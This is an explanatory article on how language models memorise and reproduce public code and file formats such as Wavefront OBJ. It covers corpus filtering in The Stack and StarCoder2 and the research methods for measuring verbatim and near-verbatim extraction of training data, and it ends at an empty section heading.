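# Memorisation of public code and file formats by language models, and what it shows about training data

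## What does it mean for a language model to reproduce a public file?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers set billions of numerical parameters by having it predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the public web, including articles, forum posts, books, source code and data files. Models sometimes reproduce parts of these documents word for word. Computer scientists call the underlying property memorisation, and have studied it for years, at first mostly as a privacy problem and more recently as a copyright one. Public code complicates the copyright problem because its owners have often allowed copying under certain conditions.

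A model can also produce a file without reciting a stored text. In *LLaMA-Mesh*, Wang, Lorraine and colleagues (2024) set out to train a language model to write 3D shapes as plain text. They noticed that two existing chat models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, could already write simple, flawed shapes in a common 3D format called OBJ. They briefly explain that there were "likely" public examples, for instance on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether the models had memorised particular files from GitHub or had only learned how such files are usually written.

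### Tokens, training and the corpus

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each assigned a number. A common word may be a single token, while a coordinate such as 0.123 takes several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one, the program adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small hardware effects. Most products instead pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives an example in which "Harry" might be followed by "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next. The model's parameters, also called weights,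 are the same on both runs, so the difference comes from the random draw.

Training sets those weights. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the training corpus, which is all the text the developer has collected for training. The aim is a model that can handle text it has never seen, but the procedure reinforces any way of predicting the right token. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a phrase from Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of". Someone who knows the book supplies "foolishness" from memory, but someone who has never read it can also guess the word, because the phrasing suggests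 the opposite of wisdom. Getting this one word right therefore doesn't show that a reader knows the book, though reproducing a whole page could.

Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining is next-token prediction on the bulk of the corpus. Fine-tuning, or post-training, is further training on a much smaller, selected set, often to make the model follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the training of the Allen Institute for AI's models in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" aimed at skills such as code and mathematics, then another 50 or 100 billion to improve the handling of long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure.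 The names of these stages are imprecise, and the U.S. Copyright Office warns against relying on them. Olmo 3's midtraining data, for example, deliberately includes instructions of the kind used in post-training.

Wang and colleagues write that a model produced OBJ files "without fine-tuning", meaning without training on their own collection of meshes. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had already gone through instruction tuning, as its name indicates, and ChatGPT-4o was a finished chat product. The observation therefore concerns models that nobody is known to have taught 3D modelling on purpose, which is a weaker claim than that they had no fine-tuning at all. Outsiders also cannot simply look up what these models were trained on. Llama is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters but not its corpus. Olmo 3 is an open-data model, so its corpus is public as well.

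### What an OBJ file contains

Wavefront Technologies, a graphics software company, introduced the OBJ format around 1990, and according to the Library of Congress' *Wavefront OBJ File Format* it remains in wide use, particularly for 3D printing. It is plain text, and each line starts with a keyword. Here is a complete file for a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base:

```
# tetrahedron
v 0 0 0
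v 1 0 0
v 0 1 0
v 0 0 1
f 1 3 2
f 1 2 4
f 1 4 3
f 2 3 4
```

The line with the hash sign is a comment, which software ignores. Each "v" line places one corner, or vertex, by its x, y and z coordinates, so "v 1 0 0" is a point one unit along the x axis. Each "f" line makes a face by listing the numbers of the corners to join. Corners are numbered from 1 in the order their "v" lines appear, so "f 1 2 4" joins the first, second and fourth points into a triangle. Fuller files also have "vn" lines, which help software shade a surface smoothly, and "vt" lines, which position an image on it, and they may refer to a companion file for colours and materials. A detailed mesh can have many thousands of lines, nearly all of them numbers.

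The syntax is very easy to learn. The numbers are harder because the faces refer to vertices by their order, so swapping two "v" lines means changing every "f" line that uses either vertex. That order is largely arbitrary. For a tetrahedron with the same four points and the same outward-facing triangles, one can list the vertices in 24 orders and the faces in 24 orders, and begin each face at any of its three vertices, which gives 24 × 24 × 81 = 46,656 different files. The same calculation for a cube with square faces gives more than 100 billion. People and export programs favour some orders over others, so these counts overstate how surprising a match would be. Still, agreement on such choices over hundreds of lines is hard to explain unless the original file influenced the output.

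### Four things an output can be

If a user asks for a 3D model and gets back a valid OBJ file, the output may be a recited file, which is a specific item from the training corpus that the model reproduces whole or nearly so. The example cube in the OBJ specification is a plausible candidate. It has eight "v" lines and six "f" lines, and the Library of Congress reprints it, as presumably do many tutorials. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "recitation" for sequences that occur many times in the corpus and uses "recollection" when a model reproduces something rare. A scan of a statue that one person uploaded once would fall under recollection. Here, both count as recited files because the text comes from one particular original, however many copies of it the corpus held.

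Probably more often, only part of the output comes from the corpus, as a recited fragment or template. Software licences are the standard example, since the same paragraphs appear at the top of countless source files. The boilerplate that opens a web page is another. But a model can also complete a template without having stored it. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction, and their test cases are sequences that repeat or count upwards. For example, some conversion programs write three new vertices for every triangle, so the faces read "f 1 2 3", "f 4 5 6", "f 7 8 9" and so on. Any model that can count will continue these lines correctly, even in a new file, so a perfect match on them is almost no evidence of memorisation, however long it runs.

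Then there is the new file in a learned format, with its syntax drawn from very many examples and its content from none in particular. A lopsided chair with valid "v" and "f" lines would be typical. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, make the point with a picture: an image generator's rendering of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is instantly recognisable, but no such photograph was there to copy, and they do not count the picture as memorisation. (It might still raise copyright questions about the character. Those are separate.)

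Finally, the output may be a copy of text already in the prompt. If a user pastes in a public file and asks the model to fix one face, the answer will match the public file almost line for line, but the match is not evidence about training. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme version, a "parrot" prompt that supplies a passage and asks for it back. The copying is obvious there, but it is easier to miss with coding assistants, which often add neighbouring files to the prompt automatically.

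Different parts of a single output can have different origins. The licence header may be recited, the geometry new, and the object names copied from the prompt, so classifying stretches of text is usually more accurate than classifying whole files.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Memorisation is a property of the model: it gives a specific training sequence a probability too high for general predictability to explain. The usual way to get at that probability is to cut a known text in two. The model receives the opening part, the prefix, as its prompt, and the question is how probable it makes the rest, the suffix. If the suffix has n tokens, its probability is a product:

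P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token after the prefix, p₂ that of the second given the prefix and the first, and so on. Small differences per token compound quickly. A fifty-token suffix has a probability of about 60 per cent if each token has a probability of 0.99, but roughly one in a quadrillion if each has a probability of 0.5. Neither figure alone is enough to judge memorisation, because predictable text such as a run of counting numbers would also score close to 1. Formal tests for memorisation therefore compare the model's score with its scores on comparable text that it never trained on.

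In an older definition written for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann count a piece of training data as memorised when someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, by any means. Read literally, this would count a counting sequence that happened to be in the corpus as memorised. The newer definition from Cooper and colleagues excludes such sequences, so it works better for file formats, where much of the text is predictable.

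Extraction means getting a model to output a memorised training sequence by prompting it. A researcher might attempt this by entering the first half of a published program to see if the model produces the second half. Regurgitation is the output of memorised training text, whether or not the user sought it. For example, a programmer who asks for a sorting function may receive a stranger's memorised one, comments included, without realising it. Memorisation happens earlier, during training, and persists in the weights even if nobody prompts for the text. Failure to extract a file does not prove that it was absent from the corpus, because some memorised text does not come out under any prompt that researchers try, and a commercial product may filter its outputs.

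A file can be "in the weights" even though, as Lemley and Cooper stress, even the people who build models generally cannot identify the numbers that hold a given text. AI companies have emphasised this. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a statistical pattern can be abstract or extremely specific, and that at the specific end the pattern is the training text. That seems right as a description of what the weights make possible, but whether it amounts to a "copy" in law is a separate question.

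A sequence is a member if it was in the training data, and a non-member if it was not. Cooper and colleagues account for near-duplicates, files almost identical to one another, by fixing a measure of difference and a tolerance. A sequence is then a member if anything in the corpus lies within the tolerance, and a tolerance of zero requires an exact match. Public code needs a rule like this because people copy repositories freely, and a file can be a member through someone else's copy even after its owner has deleted the original. The measure is harder to choose for meshes. Exporting the same shape with six decimal places instead of three changes the "v" lines but not the "f" lines, while listing the corners in a new order renumbers the "f" lines too. After both changes, a line-by-line comparison could fail to match two versions of the same object.

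### Licences, and who needs to know

Public files usually come with conditions. A permissive licence, such as the BSD licence, lets anyone reuse the code, even in a proprietary product, and the main duty is to keep the notices. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License, also allows modification, but anyone who distributes a modified version must put it under the same licence. This duty generally begins with distribution, but the Affero version extends it to software that people use over a network. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, objects to using "permissive" as the opposite of copyleft, arguing that every open-source licence is permissive and that the contrast makes copyleft conditions look like restrictions. Its *Permissive and Copyleft Are Not Antonyms* recommends talking about reciprocity instead. The objection is fair, but the terms are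 so common in work on code models that avoiding them would cause more confusion than it prevented.

A recited file may be a copy that has lost its author's name and licence, and a new file in the same format gives the repository's owner much less to object to. A model developer can try to reduce recitation by removing duplicates from the corpus or filtering outputs. Throwing out every file in the format would probably also remove the model's ability to write new ones. A court may have to decide whether the model itself contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper recount that in 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT did contain a copy of certain song lyrics, while the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

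## How do public repositories and file formats get into training data?

A public file enters a training corpus only if a crawler downloads it and it passes a series of filters. Most AI companies do not publish these steps. The best-documented case is The Stack, a family of open code datasets that BigCode began. BigCode is a research collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) ranks The Stack as the most influential resource for pretraining code models.

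Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, describe the first version. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe the second, together with the StarCoder2 models that they trained on it. The current version is Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026. Hugging Face compares the three as follows:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
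| Data up to | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Full corpus | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-duplicate removal | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | 2.0 TB, about 550 billion tokens | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Languages | 358 | 618 | 713 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because version 1 kept only files under permissive licences, while versions 2 and 3 also include files for which the software found no licence. Published counts also differ. Lozhkov and colleagues put the code in version 2's largest training set at 775 billion tokens, not 550 billion. For the first release of version 1, BigCode's *Datasets* gives a near-deduplicated size of 3 TB and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* gives 1.5 TB. The card is probably right, since Kocetkov and colleagues report 3.1 TB before near-deduplication and 1.45 TB after it.

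### Crawling, size limits and language detection

For version 1, Kocetkov and colleagues took 220.9 million repository names from GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity, and downloaded 137.4 million of the repositories. Some of the others had since been deleted or made private. The downloads contained 51.76 billion files, but only 5.28 billion were distinct, and the rest were exact copies.

Version 2 drew on the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code. For version 3, Hugging Face combined the repository lists from both sources and crawled GitHub directly. The crawl finished on 7 August 2025 with 224 million repositories. It took one snapshot of each repository's default branch, without the history. It skipped forks, which are copies of a repository under another account, unless they had at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or "like".

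The next step removes large files and binary files. The size limit was 1 MB in version 1, 10 MB after compression in version 2 and 5 MB in version 3. For an OBJ file with six decimal places and triangular faces, 5 MB corresponds to roughly 70,000 vertices and 1 MB to about 15,000, so many simple 3D models fit but detailed scans do not. Version 3 treats any file that contains a null byte as binary, which rules out many 3D formats. STL, a format common in 3D printing, has a text form and a binary form, and only the text form can pass.

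The software then tries to label each remaining file with a language and drops the files it cannot label. Version 1 chose the label by file extension. Versions 2 and 3 use go-enry, a port of the program GitHub uses to label files. go-enry has labels for data formats as well as programming languages. Version 3's listing has 43.9 billion file entries, but 13.5 billion of them have no content because the files were binary, too large or not regular files. Another 14.8 billion were readable as text, but go-enry could not identify their language. Hugging Face gives data files and domain-specific formats as examples. Only about a third of the entries therefore have content in the full corpus, even before quality filtering.

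### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, since identical files produce identical hashes (short numerical fingerprints). Near-duplicates take more work. The pipeline for versions 2 and 3 represents each file by its 5-grams, meaning every run of five consecutive words or numbers. The Jaccard similarity of files A and B is the number of 5-grams that they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

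J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical files have a score, J, of 1, and files with nothing in common have a score of 0. There are too many files to compare every pair, so the pipeline estimates J with a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each 5-gram into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each file. Every 5-gram in the two files combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that both files have the same minimum is exactly J. Version 3 repeats this with 256 hash functions and estimates J as the share of minima that match, typically to within about 0.03.

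Comparing even these short signatures for all pairs would take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing therefore divides each signature into b bands of r numbers, and two files become candidates only if they agree on at least one whole band. A pair with similarity J becomes a candidate with probability 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ. With 32 bands of 8 numbers, for example, a pair with J = 0.9 almost always becomes a candidate, compared with 85 per cent of the time for J = 0.7 and 12 per cent for J = 0.5. Version 3 checks the candidates' estimated similarity to remove false matches, which version 2 did not do. It then links all pairs at or above 0.7 into clusters. Two files can share a cluster because each is linked to a third file, even if they are not very similar to each other.

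Version 1 used a stricter threshold of 0.85 and still discarded 38.6 per cent of the permissively licensed files, or more than half of the volume. This step also removed about half of the volume in version 2, but only 13 per cent in version 3. The check for false matches and the decision to skip most forks may explain the difference.

Developers remove near-duplicate files mainly because it makes models better. When Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on permissively licensed Python, removing near-duplicates raised the share of test problems solved within 100 attempts from 27 to 37 per cent. Removing them also affects which files a model memorises.

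Deduplication usually keeps one file per cluster. Version 3 selects it by the repository's stars, then its forks, then whether the licence is permissive, and finally which repository is older. If a popular project bundles a copy of a little-known library, the corpus will keep the popular project's copy and drop the original author's. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar crawl of about 192 million repositories but keeps roughly half of each cluster.

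The method works better on prose and program code than on lists of numbers. In the earlier example, a mesh is exported once with three decimal places and once with six. If the program splits words at punctuation, each "v" line yields seven words and each triangular "f" line yields four. A typical mesh has about two triangles per vertex, and only the 5-grams in the face list match. The two files therefore share about 8 of their combined 22 5-grams per vertex, which gives a J of about 0.36, and the pipeline would treat them as unrelated.

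### What the filters remove

In version 3, the later filters remove far more data than the search for duplicates does, cutting 99.3 TB to 15.9 TB. Most of these filters come from StarCoder2. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped files that had more than 100,000 lines, very long lines or large blocks of encoded data, as well as files labelled as automatically generated. They kept a web page only if visible text made up at least a fifth of it, and removed JSON and YAML files, two common formats for structured data, if they had more than 512 lines. They also reduced the remaining JSON, XML and YAML to 8 GB.

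The team removed other formats entirely. Fifteen volunteers looked through about 1,000 file extensions, and the team excluded 130 extensions and 39 languages. The excluded languages include the 3D formats Wavefront Object (go-enry's label for OBJ), STL, COLLADA and DirectX 3D. They also include SVG, a text format for drawings; G-code, the instructions that drive 3D printers and machine tools; and CSV and TSV, two formats for data tables. The excluded extensions cover the material files that accompany OBJ models.

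Version 1 probably held few such files either. Kocetkov and colleagues did not store .csv, .tsv or .svg files, and their list of extensions recognised as languages omits .obj, .stl and .dae (COLLADA). Confusingly, that list does include .csv and .svg. *OpenCoder* (2024) uses an exclusion list nearly identical to StarCoder2's for its corpus, RefineCode, which *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation* (2026) puts at 960 billion tokens. The OpenCoder team presumably adapted the earlier list, so the similarity is weak evidence that developers independently reach the same decision.

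A second filter would catch most meshes even if OBJ were not on the list. While preparing the first StarCoder model, the BigCode team noticed that many MATLAB files held nothing but large arrays of numbers. As *StarCoder* (2023) recounts, they responded with a filter that removes files in which fewer than 25 per cent of the characters are letters. StarCoder2 extended it to every language except two kinds of assembly code, for which digits count too. The line "v 0.123 0.234 0.345" has one letter among 19 characters, or about 5 per cent. Here is how it compares with lines from some other formats:

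| Sample | Letters / characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OBJ vertex: `v 0.123 0.234 0.345` | 1 / 19 | 5% |
| OBJ face: `f 1 2 4` | 1 / 7 | 14% |
| G-code movement: `G1 X10.5 Y20.3 E0.5` | 4 / 19 | 21% |
| STL vertex: `vertex 0.123 0.234 0.345` | 6 / 24 | 25% |
| SVG circle: `<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>` | 18 / 43 | 42% |

The filter works on whole files, so a long comment can be enough for a small file to pass. The tetrahedron file shown earlier, with its one-word comment, has 19 letters in 78 characters, counting line breaks, and at 24 per cent it would just fail. A text STL file would normally pass, because phrases such as "outer loop" and "endfacet" surround its numbers. Simple SVG drawings pass easily. STL and SVG files are therefore excluded mainly by name, while an OBJ file would fail both tests.

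Counting only letters also makes a large difference. In their training runs, Kocetkov and colleagues used an older rule that required at least 25 per cent of characters to be letters or digits. The OBJ vertex line scores 68 per cent on that measure, so a developer who kept the older rule and had no list of excluded formats could have let in many meshes.

### Do OBJ and SVG survive in version 3?

Version 3 has two parts, a full corpus and a training set, which probably differ in whether they include OBJ and SVG files. The full corpus precedes quality filtering and covers 770 languages. go-enry has labels for both OBJ and SVG, so the full corpus should include files in these formats if they are under 5 MB and no restrictive licence applies. The training set covers 713 languages. Hugging Face describes its filters as those of StarCoder2 with minor adjustments, including a "curated blocklist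 of non-code languages/extensions", but does not list the blocklist's entries there.

OBJ files are therefore almost certainly missing from the training set, because the alphabetic filter would remove nearly all of them whether or not the format is on the blocklist. The absence of SVG files is less certain, because many would pass the alphabetic filter and be removed only if the blocklist still contains the format. It probably does, given where the filters came from.

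A developer can also start from the full corpus and apply different rules, or follow its file paths back to GitHub and download what the crawl left out. Tu and colleagues built their own pipeline, which selects 160 extensions and checks how much of each file consists of numbers. That check would probably exclude most meshes too. Some GitHub datasets are less strict. CommitPackFT, BigCode's collection of code changes and the messages describing them, contains SVG, though only 252 KB according to a table on Hugging Face, out of about 1.5 GB in total.

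### Other routes for a format

A model trained on such a corpus would have seen few or no complete OBJ files, but it could still have seen a lot of OBJ. Programs that export meshes have to contain the syntax. A Python script might include this line:

```
out.write(f"v {x} {y} {z}\n")
```

A test that stores a small cube as a string is ordinary code and passes every filter. So does a README file that explains an excluded format. Drawings also appear inside other files. Tu and colleagues remove long SVG paths, the strings of coordinates that trace a shape, from web scripts, which suggests that such paths are not rare. Some formats related to the excluded ones are also kept. For example, Kocetkov and colleagues recognised OpenSCAD, a language for describing solid objects as programs, and it is not on StarCoder2's exclusion list.

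Besides source files, Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on English Wikipedia, free textbooks, documentation from package managers and websites, and about 11 million questions with their answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Those questions can contain parts of files, since someone asking why their OBJ file won't load is likely to paste in a few lines of it. The team also included computational notebooks, which mix code with text and results. One version kept the printed results, so a program's numerical output could enter the corpus even though a file of the same numbers could not.

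StarCoder2's developers excluded CSV as a format, but noticed that a quarter of the notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science site, loaded CSV files. They retrieved the data for 8.6 per cent of the notebooks and placed a summary of the columns and four sample rows at the top. StarCoder2 was therefore trained on small, deliberately chosen pieces of real tables, with an explanation of the columns. It is less clear whether mesh files passed the filters for pull requests, in which programmers propose changes to a repository. One filter counted digits along with letters, which would favour meshes, but another removed files with a high proportion of hexadecimal characters, and ordinary digits may count as hexadecimal.

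Version 3 closes some of these routes, because it contains only source code and notebooks, and its training set omits the notebooks' outputs. Developers who use it will normally add other material, above all text from the general web. Lozhkov and colleagues themselves searched existing web collections, including RefinedWeb and OSCAR, for pages with programming constructs, and ended up mostly with programming blogs, tutorials and documentation. These collections derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A short OBJ file printed in a tutorial would probably survive in such a collection as part of the page's text, but a large mesh offered as a separate download probably would not.

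StarCoder2's training data appears to contain no whole mesh files. If so, any valid OBJ the model writes must draw on what it learned from fragments, explanations and code. It could still have memorised a short example from a tutorial, but it is very unlikely to be reproducing a long mesh from someone's repository. StarCoder2 is therefore a useful comparison for measuring how much whole files contribute.

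The same reasoning doesn't apply to the two models whose OBJ files Wang and colleagues noticed, or to today's leading closed models, because their training data are not public. Their developers may have filtered files as BigCode did, or may have kept millions of meshes so that the models could handle 3D data. GitHub may well have been the source, but the abundance of OBJ files there is not much evidence for this, since the best-documented pipelines start from GitHub and discard those files.

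## How is verbatim memorisation measured?

Most measurements of memorisation give a model the prefix of a known text and check whether it produces the suffix. They differ in which text is used, how close a match has to be and how many attempts the model gets. These choices can change the measured rate more than a hundredfold.

### Discoverable extraction

In the standard test, discoverable extraction, a researcher splits a 100-token sequence from the training data into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, gives the model the prefix, and lets it continue by greedy decoding. The sequence counts as extracted if the model's first 50 tokens match the suffix exactly. Each sequence has only one output to check, so the test takes little enough compute to run on many thousands of sequences.

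In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo models for verbatim memorisation. The research group EleutherAI had trained these models on The Pile, a public corpus that includes open-source code. One prompt came from a function in the Linux kernel. The largest model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, continued with the next lines of the kernel, while a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote plausible code that allocated memory instead. Testing the whole of The Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the team used samples of about 50,000 sequences.

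Models reproduce more memorised text when given a longer prefix. In a sample weighted towards heavily duplicated text, GPT-J completed 33 per cent of sequences after a 50-token prefix and 65 per cent after 450 tokens. Some memorised text therefore appears only if the prompt already contains a long stretch of the original, which few ordinary users would supply.

The suffix has to be long enough that a model is unlikely to guess it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that with 10-token suffixes, a model completed articles written after its training about a quarter as often as articles it had trained on. A 50-token suffix is much harder to guess, but the amount of content it covers depends on the format. Fifty tokens average 127 characters in The Pile, but cover only about four vertices of an OBJ file if a coordinate such as 0.123 takes three or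 four tokens. Some researchers use 32 tokens for both the prefix and the suffix. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) does this, but also questions whether such a strict test gives a robust definition of memorisation.

One weakness of the test is that only one continuation counts as correct. A prefix from a widely copied source file may have several continuations, one for each version of the file, and the model may produce a different one from the one the researcher is checking against. For sequences that occurred about 100 times in The Pile, Carlini and Lee's team found that 15.8 per cent of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6 per cent matched text somewhere in the corpus. Searching the whole corpus for every output took too much computation for their other experiments.

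### Probabilistic extraction

Greedy decoding also fails if the correct token is the model's second choice at even one position. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculate how likely the model is to produce the suffix. They run the known sequence through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. If the product is p, the chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n independent attempts is

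1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails.

In their example, a model called Pythia 12B receives a 50-token prefix. Its first choice is correct for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token is only its second choice. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token there and the output drifts away from the original, so the standard test records a failure. Yet if the model gets the 37th token right, its first choice is correct all the way to the end, and the probability of the whole suffix is 16.2 per cent. Numbers like this arise easily: 49 tokens with a probability of 0.98 and one with a probability of 0.44 multiply to about 0.16. The formula then gives:

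| Attempts | Chance of at least one exact copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 6 | 65% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 17 | 95% |

The result depends on the decoding settings. Hayes and Swanberg's team mainly use top-k sampling with k = 40, which keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities. If any correct token falls outside the top 40, p is exactly zero.

On 10,000 Enron emails from The Pile, Pythia 2.8B had a greedy extraction rate of 1.3 per cent. With unlimited attempts, the rate rose to 9.04 per cent. The rate with unlimited attempts was far lower for emails that the model had not trained on, so chance explains little of the increase. The greedy rate can also overstate what users will see. If a sequence counts only when it has at least a 50 per cent chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needs about 17 attempts per sequence to match its greedy rate. The choice of test can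 also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower probabilistic rate at every number of attempts.

Researchers must also decide how small a probability should count. A common minimum is 0.001, or an average of about 0.87 per token for a 50-token suffix. At that probability, about 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one exact copy. A suffix can have a probability far below this and still be much more likely than comparable text from outside the training data. Cooper and colleagues calculate that at a probability of 10⁻²¹ and a thousand attempts per second, reaching a 95 per cent chance would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore suggest calling memorised text extractable only if it is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3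 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

This method needs the model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but commercial chat products often do not provide them. The method still requires an exact match.

### Near-verbatim matches

An exact test rejects a 50-token passage if a single comma has changed. The usual remedy is to measure edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) counts text as "approximately memorized" if the edit distance is at most 10 per cent, or five tokens in a 50-token suffix. On average, the Gemma 3 models showed about 24 times as much approximate memorisation as exact memorisation. The later *VaultGemma* (2025) applies the same rule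 to about a million training samples. It reports no detectable memorisation in a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the weights.

BLEU is a looser measure from machine translation. It scores an output from 0 to 1 by how many of its short word sequences also occur in the reference text, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) count a suffix as memorised if its BLEU score is above 0.75. They chose this threshold by looking at examples, and found up to twice as many cases with it as with exact matching. They warn that it may miss some real cases and wrongly include others.

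Neither measure accounts for whether a change affects how the program works. Renaming a variable that a function uses ten times counts as at least ten edits, though the program works the same way. Changing "<" to "<=" counts as one edit but can break the program.

Combining edit distance with probabilities is difficult because a suffix has so many near-copies. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given 50-token suffix in at most two positions. Repeated sampling avoids listing them, but it takes about 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of 0.001 reliably. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs much less computation.

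Beam search keeps several possible continuations at once. Their version works like this:

1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations and discard the rest.
3. Extend each of these with its own 40 most probable tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, but keep all the candidates from the last step.
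5. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix.

The sum is a lower bound because the search may have discarded other near-copies. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. It works because a memorised suffix must have a high probability at nearly every step, so close copies of it tend to stay among the best 20 candidates.

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3 per cent chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6 per cent chance of producing it within five edits. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of the book fell below the 0.001 minimum for exact copies but reached it once near-copies counted. Many of the differences were as small as the spacing around a dash. The team also tested Olmo 2 32B, an open-data model, on 10,000 sequences from the Wikipedia articles in its training data:

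| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The results of the strictest and loosest tests therefore differ by a factor of about four on the same sequences and model. Allowing edits had a much smaller effect here than for Gemma 3, where it produced a 24-fold increase. This is probably partly because exact matches were so rare in Gemma 3 that even a few near-copies made a large relative difference.

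Longer works need a different score because small discrepancies accumulate. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models and counted only long, nearly exact passages that appeared in the right order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book in one run, but most experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less.

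### Searching for matches in free output

All of these tests need a known text. A researcher can also let the model write freely and search its output for training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated text in three ways and ranked each set of results in six ways, looking for passages to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability. They took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. GPT-2's developers helped check these 1,800 against the unpublished training data, and more than 600 were verbatim copies.

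Checking outputs by hand limits how much memorised text researchers can find. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check for nine models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had written a billion tokens. They then searched for the output in the training data using a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This order lets a program look up a passage much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

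A match had to be at least 50 tokens long. The team had compared news articles with older training data and found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of the models' output tokens were in such matches. This share can be misleading, because a model that repeats one licence a thousand times would score highly while revealing very little of its training data. The team therefore also counted distinct 50-token strings, and found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million per model.

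Counts of memorised strings from free generation depend on how much text the model generates. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct memorised strings than GPT-J, but GPT-J overtook it with many more prompts. After 500 times as much output, GPT-J had produced more than 30 million such strings. Free generation therefore gives a minimum for what a model has memorised, and a low count may only mean that the researchers stopped early.

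The search also misses near-copies and anything that the model rarely writes without a specific prompt. Nasr and Carlini's team discarded matches with low entropy, meaning very repetitive or predictable text, such as lists of numbers. This sensibly removes sequences that any model could continue, but it might also remove a 3D mesh that the model had memorised.

### Reproduction in ordinary use

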